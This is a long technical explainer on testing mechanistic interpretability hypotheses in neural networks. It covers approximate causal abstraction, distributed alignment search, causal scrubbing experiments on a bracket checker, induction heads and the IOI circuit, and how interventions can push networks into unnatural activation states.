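Trained networks almost never satisfy the commuting equation exactly, so researchers need a measure of how nearly they do. The 2025 paper defines approximate transformation by the score

Stat over i from P of Sim(τ(L after i), H after ω(i)).

The researcher has three choices to make:

- Sim, the similarity measure, compares the two results of one intervention.
- P, the distribution over interventions, determines how often each one occurs in the test.
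- Stat, the summary statistic, turns the individual comparisons into one number.

An example adapted from the paper shows how much these choices matter. A network adds two digits and outputs only the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. The hypothesis leaves out the step that drops the tens digit, so it predicts 15. The interventions set the two digits. The hypothesis is wrong by 10 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs and right for the others.

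| Similarity measure | Digits in the test | Summary statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 to 9 | Mean | 55% |
| Absolute difference | 0 to 9 | Mean | 4.5 |
| Absolute difference | 0 to 9 | Maximum | 10 |
| Exact match | 0 to 4 | Mean | 100% |

IIA checks whether outputs match exactly and averages the results. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, instead uses the maximum distance between outputs, so one bad intervention is enough to reject a hypothesis. An average also doesn't show where a hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by looking for regions of the input space where the hypothesis always holds. In the example, the pairs that sum to less than 10 form such a region.

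The distribution P matters most for the worry that interventions put the network into unnatural, off-distribution states. A researcher can choose P to exclude those interventions, but can also choose it to exclude the ones on which the hypothesis would fail, as restricting the digits to 0–4 does.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues describe the older circuit tests as causal abstraction with a hypothesis of only three variables: the input X, the output Y and a switch Z. When Z is 0, Y is the network's ordinary output. When Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that the circuit should produce by itself. Ablating everything outside the circuit corresponds to setting Z to 1, and the commuting equation then requires the circuit to preserve the behaviour. The hypothesis doesn't represent what the circuit's parts compute, so passing the test can't show what they compute.

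They place causal scrubbing in the same category, even though its hypotheses can be much more detailed. The detailed hypothesis only determines which inputs may supply activations. The researcher never intervenes on it, so it yields no predictions about what happens when one of its variables changes. Every scrubbed run corresponds to setting the switch Z to 1, regardless of which activations are swapped. In terms of approximate transformation, P draws random inputs and random scrubbed runs, Sim is 1 when the network's output stays the same and 0 otherwise, and Stat is the mean.

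This is right about what causal scrubbing compares, but it understates how much the detailed hypothesis matters. Changing the hypothesis's equivalence classes changes which swaps are allowed, which changes P and can change the score. The translation is also inexact. Redwood Research compares average losses, whereas the recast version compares outputs run by run. The recast version also draws a separate random input for each unimportant parent of a node, whereas Redwood's algorithm uses the same input for all of them.

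### Distributed alignment search

The alignments described so far give each variable its own neurons. A network may instead spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes p AND q for two bits. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits after a 20° rotation:

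h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping p should change the output to "true". The swap takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and leaves h₂ = 0.94 from the base. They sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails, even though swapping p gives the predicted output for the other 15 of the 16 base–source pairs.

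Rotating the hidden state back by 20° gives two new coordinates that equal p and q. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which corresponds to h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted. Every other swap of these coordinates also gives the predicted answer.

In this network, the wrong alignment also creates an off-distribution state, (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces. The right alignment creates (0.60, 1.28), which is the network's ordinary state on (1, 1).

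Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. For one variable and one source, the swap is

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source].

R is the rotation and Rᵀ reverses it. D keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while I − D does the opposite. The formula rotates both hidden states, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The network then continues from h_new as usual.

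To find R, DAS minimises the total, over many base and source inputs, of

CE(network's output after the swap, hypothesis's output after the swap).

CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives a low probability to the answer the hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent adjusts R while the network and the hypothesis stay fixed. The researcher can then measure IIA on swaps not used in training, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does.

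In the original method, the researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, usually by trying several options. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

DAS can find structure that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and tested the hypothesis that the network computes whether the items in each pair match. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on the swaps it was trained on. The best alignment to groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%, compared with about 50% by chance.

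DAS doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines it for any invertible function and sets aside some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. More flexible functions can capture variables that no rotation isolates, but they also give the search more ways to fit a false hypothesis. The objective rewards only correct outputs, so even a rotation can succeed by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

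### What matching outputs leaves open

The commuting equation covers every variable in the hypothesis, but IIA checks only the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses a single quantity from the high-level model and leaves out its variables, mechanisms and graph.

Suppose someone adds to the sum hypothesis a variable E, which records whether S is even, and matches it with a part of the network that has no effect on the output. The hypothesis doesn't use E to compute its output either, so swapping E changes neither output. The two outputs therefore always agree, and IIA can be 100%. Checking the full equation would reveal the error, because changing S from 3 to 8 should change E from "odd" to "even", but the matched part of the network doesn't represent evenness and wouldn't change accordingly.

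The original sum example doesn't have this problem. Its intermediate values, S and a copy of c, don't depend on each other, so a swap at one has no intermediate effects to check. Geiger and colleagues argue that in this case, agreement on the output for all pairs of inputs, at both locations, establishes constructive abstraction. Output agreement isn't enough when one intermediate variable feeds another, or when a variable has no effect on the output.

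Perfect agreement can also leave it unclear what a location represents. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, on judging whether one sentence implies another that differs in one word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". DAS found a part of one layer that seemed to represent whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. Within that part, a further search found separate directions for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The layer apparently stored the words themselves, and the model compared them later. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish the two explanations. The same check on the hierarchical equality network stayed near chance, which suggests that the network had already compared the objects and stored only the result.

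The standard definition of causal abstraction also allows network variables in the leftover group without testing whether they are irrelevant, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They compared more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations. Only causal metrics reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the test also intervened on the leftover variables. An interchange intervention normally keeps those variables at their base-input values or lets them respond to the swap. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations it treats as unimportant in every run, so it tests their irrelevance directly.

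## What have these tests found in actual models?

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing along with trials on two small transformers, one that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced and one that predicts text that repeats. In both cases the researchers began with an explanation they found plausible, and the test showed that it was incomplete.

### A network that checks brackets

The bracket-checking network has three layers with two attention heads each and reads strings of up to 40 brackets. A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires as many opening brackets as closing ones. The horizon test requires that, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test. The network classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

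Earlier work had convinced the researchers that the network runs both tests. An early head measures the proportion of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string. Later layers turn these proportions into test results. Two heads then pass the count result to the output, and a third passes the horizon result.

The simplest version of this explanation recovered 88% of the loss, despite an error that could not be detected from the score alone. Plots of the heads' outputs suggested that the two count heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. Features that distinguish balanced from unbalanced strings tend to occur together in this dataset, so naming a slightly wrong feature lowers the score only a little.

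The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific. One addition described where the count heads get their information, and another described what each position contributes to the horizon head's input. The table below gives the percentage of loss recovered, measured against both Redwood's shuffled-label baseline and a constant guess. The constant guess always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of strings that are balanced, and has a loss of about 0.57.

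| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered, against shuffled labels | Recovered, against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The same, plus the check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 4% |
| First-bracket version, plus the horizon test by position | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

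The full explanation therefore does worse than a model that ignores the brackets. The researchers acknowledged this in a later comment and said they probably should have included the comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network remains very confident, which inflates its loss. The network's accuracy gives this view some support, since it was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

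Part of the drop comes from how the test treats the horizon head. This head signals "unbalanced" if any position looks wrong, and the hypothesis lets the algorithm draw each position from a different string. If one replacement in 50 causes a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 replacements is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A description that is nearly right at every position can therefore fail on most balanced strings. The first version of the position-by-position hypothesis had a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings and recovered 77% overall. The score rose to 84% when the researchers accounted for the early head also attending somewhat to brackets before the current position.

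In another experiment, the score rose for what the researchers believe was a bad reason. They extended the 77% hypothesis with claims about how the network computes its input at each position. More claims permit more swaps, which should normally lower the score, but it rose to 84% because drawing the pieces of each input separately happened to do less damage than drawing them together. The researchers concluded that a good score needs a further check, such as an opponent who looks for ways to make the hypothesis fail.

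A hypothesis can also score well when one of its claims contributes little to the score. The hypothesis that the count heads rely on the early head's output recovered 88%. When the researchers instead replaced that output with its value on a random string, the score was still 84%, so the evidence that this head matters to the count heads is a difference of four percentage points.

### Induction heads

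The other network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers studied its induction heads, which help the model continue text that has appeared before. If "Dursley" occurs earlier in a passage and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", these heads find the earlier "Durs" and make "ley", which followed it, a more likely prediction. The general pattern is A B … A, with B as the prediction, where A and B are tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads.

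An attention head forms a query at the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies a value from wherever the two match. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head's key comes from this mark, while its query and value come directly from the tokens. At the second "Durs", the query therefore matches the key at "ley", which was marked with the first "Durs".

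*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help predict the next token. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text than the rest of the network did. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
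|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves some first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces the intact heads with a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account did worst on the query. The first revision accounted for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token and so changing its representation predictably. The induction heads could now use this effect, but the first-layer attention patterns still came from the other text, so any dependence on how those patterns vary with context would lower the score.

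The next revision covered matches longer than one token. For example, "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the match includes both "D" and "urs". The researchers tried different sets of positions and found that the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaging their attention over many texts blurs this pattern, because the copies can be anywhere. Leaving those heads and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91%, the highest in the series. But this version explained less, because it included no claim about what the untouched heads do.

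The final revision in the main series gives a more informative explanation but scores lower. A first-layer head that attends to copies of a token produces the same output as if it attended to the token itself. The researchers therefore split each such head's output into two parts: an estimate that assumes the head attends only to the current token, and a residual taken from the other text. This version recovered 86%. A further refinement recovered 89% by describing where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or a curly quotation mark.

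These percentages are not comparable with those for the bracket checker because they are measured on a narrower scale. The standard account left a gap of only about 0.034 in loss, which is 65% of what the induction heads contribute but would almost certainly be a tiny share of the gap between the model and shuffled labels. The narrower scale made the test more informative.

The experiments were also simpler than full causal scrubbing. Each run combined only two texts, and the hypotheses mostly specified which connections matter, not what each part represents. The results show that the standard account leaves out several routes by which information reaches the induction heads, but they don't establish that the revised versions correctly describe what the heads compute. Some of the researchers who had proposed the standard account guessed in advance roughly how much it would recover, so they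 evidently did not consider it complete.

### The IOI circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's logit difference in its original test, which used mean ablation. Variengien, who had worked on that circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing at Redwood Research. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with different names.

In the first experiment, he allowed information to pass through the MLP blocks on every path, because the original work had made no claims about them. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. In the second, he specified more of the paths by which information reaches the heads in the circuit, and the scrubbed model kept 22%. The standard deviation across sentences was 57 percentage points in the first experiment, but he used 100 sentences, so the uncertainty in the average is about 6 points, far too little to explain the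 fall from 87%.

Variengien gives two reasons for the fall. First, resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task, as Li and Janson also found. Second, causal scrubbing tests paths, while the original test ablated whole heads. Suppose that head A influences head C through head B, and that the circuit includes all three heads but not the connection between B and C. The original test keeps all three heads, so C still receives the right information from B. A test of paths replaces what C receives from B because the circuit omits that connection, and this lowers the score.

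He concluded that the explanation was worse than the original score had led him to think, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit might still be one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but many other paths also matter, and he knew of no short way to describe them.

An early version of the original project used mean ablation in a way that preserved information useful for the task, which made parts of the circuit look unimportant. This problem helped inspire causal scrubbing.

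### What the researchers made of the percentages

Buck Shlegeris, the author who regretted having been so sure what these numbers meant, wrote that a result like 95% would have inclined him to call an explanation basically correct. The actual results were low enough that he called the explanations partially correct. He thought it plausible that they were good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

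Even a hypothesis that recovers 95% of the loss could miss much of what a model can do. Suppose that random guessing has a loss of 10, a large language model has a loss of 2.1, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.6. The hypothesis then recovers 94% of the gap between random guessing and the full model. But a model a hundred times smaller might also have a loss of 2.6, in which case the missing 6% could include everything the large model can do that the small one can't.

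Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help researchers with tasks such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Causal scrubbing could guide the search for explanations, and these tasks would test whether the search had succeeded.

In a later review of the Redwood Research post, he called the metric by far the most reasonable one available and said the project's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability. The induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people had described, and the IOI results were mediocre. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and doubted that anyone would. These results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and he was glad they did.

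A co-author agreed that the work was valuable but said it had found more uses than the review implied. He had used his own version of the test to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. The co-author also thought that few people had adopted the method partly because it kept showing that explanations were not very faithful.

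The modular arithmetic results suggest that a good explanation can pass the test. If combining so many activations always broke the network, even correct explanations would fail, and low scores would be weak evidence against an explanation. But the modular arithmetic networks are small and perform one exact algorithm, so the test may still be too strict for a language model with many overlapping mechanisms.

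### Causal abstraction in a larger model

Causal abstraction has given more encouraging results in a much larger model. *Interpretability at Scale* applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price and two limits and asked the model to answer "yes" only if the price lay between them. The researchers compared several hypotheses about how Alpaca does this, all of which give the right answer on every ordinary prompt.

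The hypothesis that fitted well has two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. A hypothesis that the model measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range fitted less well. The locations DAS found for the two variables still worked when the researchers changed the inputs and the instructions.

The Alpaca test leaves the rest of the model running normally, so an explanation can pass by being right about two variables even if it omits most of the computation that produces them and turns them into an answer. Passing therefore doesn't show that Alpaca is better understood than the bracket checker.

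Researchers have since built a public benchmark for comparing ways to locate such variables. It includes two well-studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two less-studied sets of multiple-choice questions. Part of the test data is private so that nobody can tune a method to it. DAS located the variables best. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many rarely active features without using a hypothesis, and these features did no better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark ranks search methods for a given hypothesis, so a method can rank first even if the hypothesis describes only part of what the model does.

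### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with a loss of 0.15. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

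One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, controls whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

The researchers tested each circuit by mean ablation, expecting that any errors in the method would mostly make a circuit look worse than it is. They averaged over all the training data, which removes more information than averaging over prompts for a single task, because the single-task average would preserve whatever those prompts have in common, such as an open string.

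Causal scrubbing would test more than mean ablation does. Mean ablation leaves the nodes inside the circuit alone, so it can show that those 12 nodes are enough to do the task, but not that one of them represents the type of quotation mark. To test that claim, causal scrubbing would swap that node's activation between prompts with the same type of mark and check whether the model still answered correctly. It would also give the nodes outside the circuit varying, natural values instead of constants.

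Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes by hand, replacing activations one experiment at a time. They did this for three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of researcher time on each. Unlike causal scrubbing, these checks don't produce a single score for the whole explanation. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the researchers also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. They consider this harmless, but the circuit they describe is therefore a slightly edited version of the one in the model.

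The bracket-counting circuit passed the kind of test Shlegeris had recommended. The proposed explanation is that the circuit measures a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because the test used the whole model without modifying its internal states, so ablation can't have produced the result.

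It is less clear how widely the approach can be used. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers do not expect them to match the best ordinary models. They struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, but describe those results as preliminary.

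### How much the score depends on the test

The IOI circuit's fall from 87% to 50% raises the question of how much these scores depend on the procedure. Miller and colleagues examined this for the IOI circuit and two others, one that completes the documentation of Python functions and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that small, apparently reasonable changes in procedure often changed the faithfulness score substantially.

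They identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to use as the replacement
- whether to ablate at every token or only at particular ones
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

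"Interpretability in the Wild" describes the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tests it by ablating nodes, which cannot reveal a missing connection.

The direction of the intervention can matter just as much. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can run the model on the original sentence and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted sentence, in which the names are different. Or the researcher can run the model on the corrupted sentence and restore the circuit's original activations. Miller and colleagues point out that in the second test, information from the restored nodes can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit. A circuit with missing edges can therefore pass the second test and fail the first.

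The result also depends on how behaviour is measured. The IOI circuit does well on the average logit difference, where overshooting on one sentence can cancel falling short on another. It does not do well when researchers instead measure how far the circuit is from the full model on each sentence and average those distances. The circuit reproduces the model's typical preference for the right name much better than its responses to individual sentences.

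Causal scrubbing makes some of these choices in advance, since it always works with paths and always resamples. Miller and colleagues left path-based tests out of their experiments because of the compute they need, so their results don't show how stable causal scrubbing scores are. The bracket and induction experiments suggest that those scores also depend heavily on the details, particularly which pieces the algorithm samples together and what counts as zero.

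In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests instead of reporting a percentage. They tested whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains any unnecessary parts. They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The criteria can therefore be met, although a hand-built network is an easy case because it was designed to have a clean circuit.

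## Does resampling keep a network in its natural states?

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled kind of ablation because "every ablation is a naturally-occurring set of activations". This is true of the part being replaced, but the replacement comes from a different input than the rest of the network's activations, so the network as a whole may be in a state it never reaches without intervention.

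Causal scrubbing combines many replacements in each run, which makes the network more likely to enter states that it wouldn't reach on ordinary inputs. Chan and colleagues prove two results about what these replacements preserve.

### The preservation lemma

By the preservation lemma, each combination of values feeding into a node of the interpretation is exactly as frequent in scrubbed runs as in ordinary ones. Rare combinations stay rare, and those that never occur in ordinary runs never occur in scrubbed ones. In the three-number example, node D receives a yes-or-no answer from each of A and B. If both answers are "yes" on 36% of the dataset, both will be "yes" in 36% of scrubbed runs.

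The proof follows the reference inputs backwards from the output. The output's reference input is a random draw from the dataset, and each new reference input, considered by itself, is also a random draw. Suppose the dataset has ten inputs, three of which are equivalent at the next node. The current reference input is one of those three with probability 3/10. If it is, the algorithm picks each of the three with probability 1/3, so each has a 1/10 chance of becoming the next reference input. The same argument works at every level of the graph.

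The algorithm only swaps in inputs that give the same interpreted value, so each node of the interpretation receives the values it would have received on its own reference input. That input is an ordinary sample from the dataset, so the values occur as often as they normally would.

### The maximum-entropy theorem

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. Many ways of choosing the copies of the input in the treeified graph satisfy the preservation lemma, and by the theorem, the algorithm's way has the highest entropy. The algorithm therefore preserves the correlations that the lemma requires and removes as much other structure as possible.

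The proof draws a cut across the graph just before the output and moves it back towards the inputs, one node at a time. Let y be the value of the node that the cut is about to pass, x the values that feed into that node, and z all the other values on the cut. Then

H(x, z) = H(x) + H(y, z) − H(y) − I(x; z | y),

where H is entropy and I(x; z | y) is the information that x and z share once y is known. The lemma fixes H(x) and H(y), and the previous step has already made H(y, z) as large as possible. The last term cannot be negative. It is zero here because the algorithm chooses x on the basis of y alone, so H(x, z) is as large as it can be. Once the cut reaches the inputs, this proves the theorem.

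The entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each node discards. For example, a random digit from 0 to 9 carries 3.32 bits of information. A node that records only whether the digit is greater than 3 keeps 0.97 bits and discards the other 2.35, which resampling can vary. The inputs in a run therefore differ more under a hypothesis in which the network ignores more information.

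### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Both results are about values in the interpretation and guarantee nothing about the network's activations. Suppose the second number in the three-number dataset is always one more than the first. In a scrubbed run, A might process a 4 while B processes a 9. In the interpretation, D receives two "yes" answers, just as it would if the numbers were 4 and 5. But no input in the dataset has a 4 followed by a 9, so in the network D may receive two activations that never occur together.

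Resampling can give a node D a pair of activations that come from different inputs. D may then compute an activation that it never has on any single input. The next node combines this activation with others that come from still other inputs. The activations of important nodes may therefore be unnatural even when each is considered alone.

The bracket-checking experiments mixed up to 51 inputs in a run, and the researchers had to add their own rule to exclude some strange combinations. When they replaced the horizon head's input at a position, the new string had to be long enough to have a bracket at that position. Without this rule, the head could have received several end-of-string markers at once, and the researchers did not want to make any claim about that case.

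### Two copies of one bit

An invented example shows how the hypothesis determines whether a state is natural. A network reads a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, stores it in two activations, u and v, and outputs their average. In ordinary runs, u and v are both 0 or both 1, so the output equals b.

| How the test treats u and v | How often they disagree |
|---|---|
| Both represent b | Never |
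| Both are unimportant and share one random input | Never |
| Both are unimportant and get separate random inputs | Half the time |
| u represents b and v is unimportant | Half the time |

When both activations represent b, they both match the reference input. When they share a random input, they match each other, though their value may be wrong. In the other two cases, the output is 0.5 half the time, which never happens naturally.

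The preservation lemma holds in all four cases. If a hypothesis treats v as unimportant, the interpretation contains no information about v, so the lemma does not require v to agree with u. Each activation is also natural on its own, since it is 0 and 1 equally often.

Checking each part separately can therefore miss the problem. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other AI models during training. It flags a replaced activation if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean of the component's natural distribution, after adjusting for correlations within the component. If u and v belonged to different components, the library would flag neither, because 0 and 1 are each only one standard deviation from the mean of 0.5. It could detect the disagreement if u and v were two coordinates of the same component.

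*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a similar check on Gemma 3, a language model from Google. After the interventions, activations had 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, which is within the natural variation between trials (0.90 to 1.11). This is some reassurance about the changed activations, but it doesn't show that they fit with activations elsewhere in the network.

### Which correlations should a test keep?

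Chan and colleagues write that the mixed inputs should be "somewhat reasonable", meaning that they should keep some of the correlations in the training data that a hypothesis leaves out. They are not sure which correlations matter.

Causal scrubbing uses the same random input for all the unimportant parents of a node, partly because sampling every unimportant activation separately would often make the loss very high. Researchers would then want to add claims about which activations belong together, so sharing an input by default makes hypotheses simpler to state. A researcher can also require all the unimportant activations in the network to come from the same input.

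The default preserves the correlation between u and v only if both are unimportant and feed into the same node. If they feed into different nodes, the algorithm gives them separate random inputs, and their effects may conflict when they combine later in the network. The default also doesn't preserve the correlation when the hypothesis labels u as representing b and leaves v out. Whether the network stays in a natural state thus depends partly on how the researcher draws the graph. The maximum-entropy theorem doesn't determine which correlations to keep, because it only describes how thoroughly the algorithm removes those the hypothesis doesn't preserve.

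### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction can also put a network in an unnatural state, as the sum example showed. In the network with two copies of a bit, suppose b is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. If the hypothesis aligns its variable for b with u alone, the swap sets u to 1 and leaves v at 0, so the copies differ. If it aligns the variable with u and v together, both become 1, which is the network's natural state when b is 1. The alignment determines whether the state is natural, much as the labels on u and v do in causal scrubbing.

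*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes recursive interchange interventions, which set a variable to a value it took during an earlier intervention. Swapping u alone makes the average 0.5, and a recursive intervention could then insert that 0.5 into another run. Even the inserted value would then be one that no input produces.

Causal scrubbing usually mixes more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe it as intervening on every connection in the network. It can also combine inputs in ways that require treeifying the graph. Suppose the input feeds into B and C, B also feeds into C, and B and C both feed into the output. Swaps at B and C can combine at most two inputs at the output, because setting both nodes removes the influence of the base input. In the treeified graph, C can receive a different copy of B from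 the one that goes to the output, so three inputs can combine at the output.

However, an interchange intervention can put both the hypothesis and the network into an unnatural state. Suppose a hypothesis has separate variables for u and v and averages them. If only one is swapped, the two variables differ and the hypothesis predicts an output of 0.5, so the network's response is a fair test of the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing makes no such prediction when u and v differ.

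### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstractions can limit the effects of unnatural combinations. The researcher checks each step of the hypothesis separately instead of changing an activation and running the network to the end.

Let X be a variable in the hypothesis and N the matching node in the network. The researcher takes the activations that feed into N and requires that

τ(N's output) = X's output, given τ(the activations feeding into N).

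τ is the alignment map, and the requirement is the commuting equation applied to a single step. Researchers can learn the maps for intermediate variables from data, but the map for the final output must leave that output unchanged. Otherwise a hypothesis could map every output to the same constant and pass the test without explaining anything.

The activations feeding into N can all come from one input, or each can come from a different input. If they come from different inputs, each activation still has its natural distribution, but the combination may be unnatural. The result of the step is only translated and compared, so it never affects later parts of the network.

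Within the step, it still matters whether u and v come from the same input. For example, one hypothesis is that the output is a copy of u, with no mention of v. When u and v come from the same input, their average always equals u, so the hypothesis passes. It fails when they come from separate inputs, because the average is then 0.5 half the time. Local checks stop an unnatural combination from spreading, but the researcher must still decide which activations to take from the same input.

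Checking steps separately also changes which explanations pass. A hypothesis can treat a node as constant if its value is the same throughout the dataset, even if the node would behave differently under an intervention. But the test can reject an invented intermediate variable that has no effect on the output, such as E in the sum example.

Small errors also have less influence, because local errors are added up instead of being passed on to later steps. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the hypothesis describes the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. The hypothesis is almost exactly right about every step, but over a long simulation the rounding errors grow until the two results are completely different. A test that compares only final outputs would therefore reject the hypothesis.

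Méloux and colleagues describe a related criterion, dynamic causal consistency, which requires interventions on an explanation to correctly predict the target system's next internal state. It also checks individual steps, but it explicitly tests the effects of interventions.

### Do unnatural states matter for explaining ordinary behaviour?

A causal scrubbing hypothesis explains a network's average score on a dataset. If u and v, two copies of the same value, always agree on that dataset, the researcher may not need to know what the network would do if they disagreed. Either copy is enough to predict every output, so it is unclear in what sense the other is important. A test that gives them different values penalises the hypothesis for leaving out behaviour that never occurs on the dataset. Redwood Research worried that swaps between different equivalence classes might make a correct hypothesis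 fail. The same worry applies to causal scrubbing's own swaps when they break correlations that the network needs.

One reply is that the mixed state isn't meant to imitate a natural one. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends treating the method as a way to compute a prediction of the hypothesis. Shlegeris similarly describes the score as how well the model would do if it relied only on the correlations stated in the explanation. If the score falls when u and v disagree, the network relies on their agreement, and an explanation that omits this is incomplete.

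This reply is convincing if the explanation is meant to describe the mechanism. "The network copies u" and "the network averages u and v" predict the same output on every ordinary input, but only the second describes what the network does. The reply is weaker when the score falls because a later node responds badly to a combination that never occurred in training. The network then depends on the correlation only in that it malfunctions without it. There may be many such correlations, and listing them all would make an explanation longer without adding anything about how the network performs the task.

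How much this matters also depends on the explanation's purpose. Redwood Research hopes that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help judge whether a model's internal workings imply bad behaviour that random testing is unlikely to find, such as failures that are very rare or happen only outside the training distribution. An explanation that is accurate only on the original dataset would be of little use for this.

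But an unusual input is different from an unnatural internal state. If u and v copy b on every possible input, no input can make them disagree, so resampling them separately reveals nothing about how the network will behave in use. If they agree only because of a regularity in the dataset, a new input could make them disagree, and resampling them separately could reveal the resulting failure in advance.

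## When does an unnatural state give a false result?

A test that puts a network into an unnatural state gives a false result only if that state changes the outcome in a way that misrepresents what the network normally does.

### How common are unnatural states?

Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates of an activation will almost always produce some unnatural states. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the other gives (r, r). Each coordinate has a natural value, but the point is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc.

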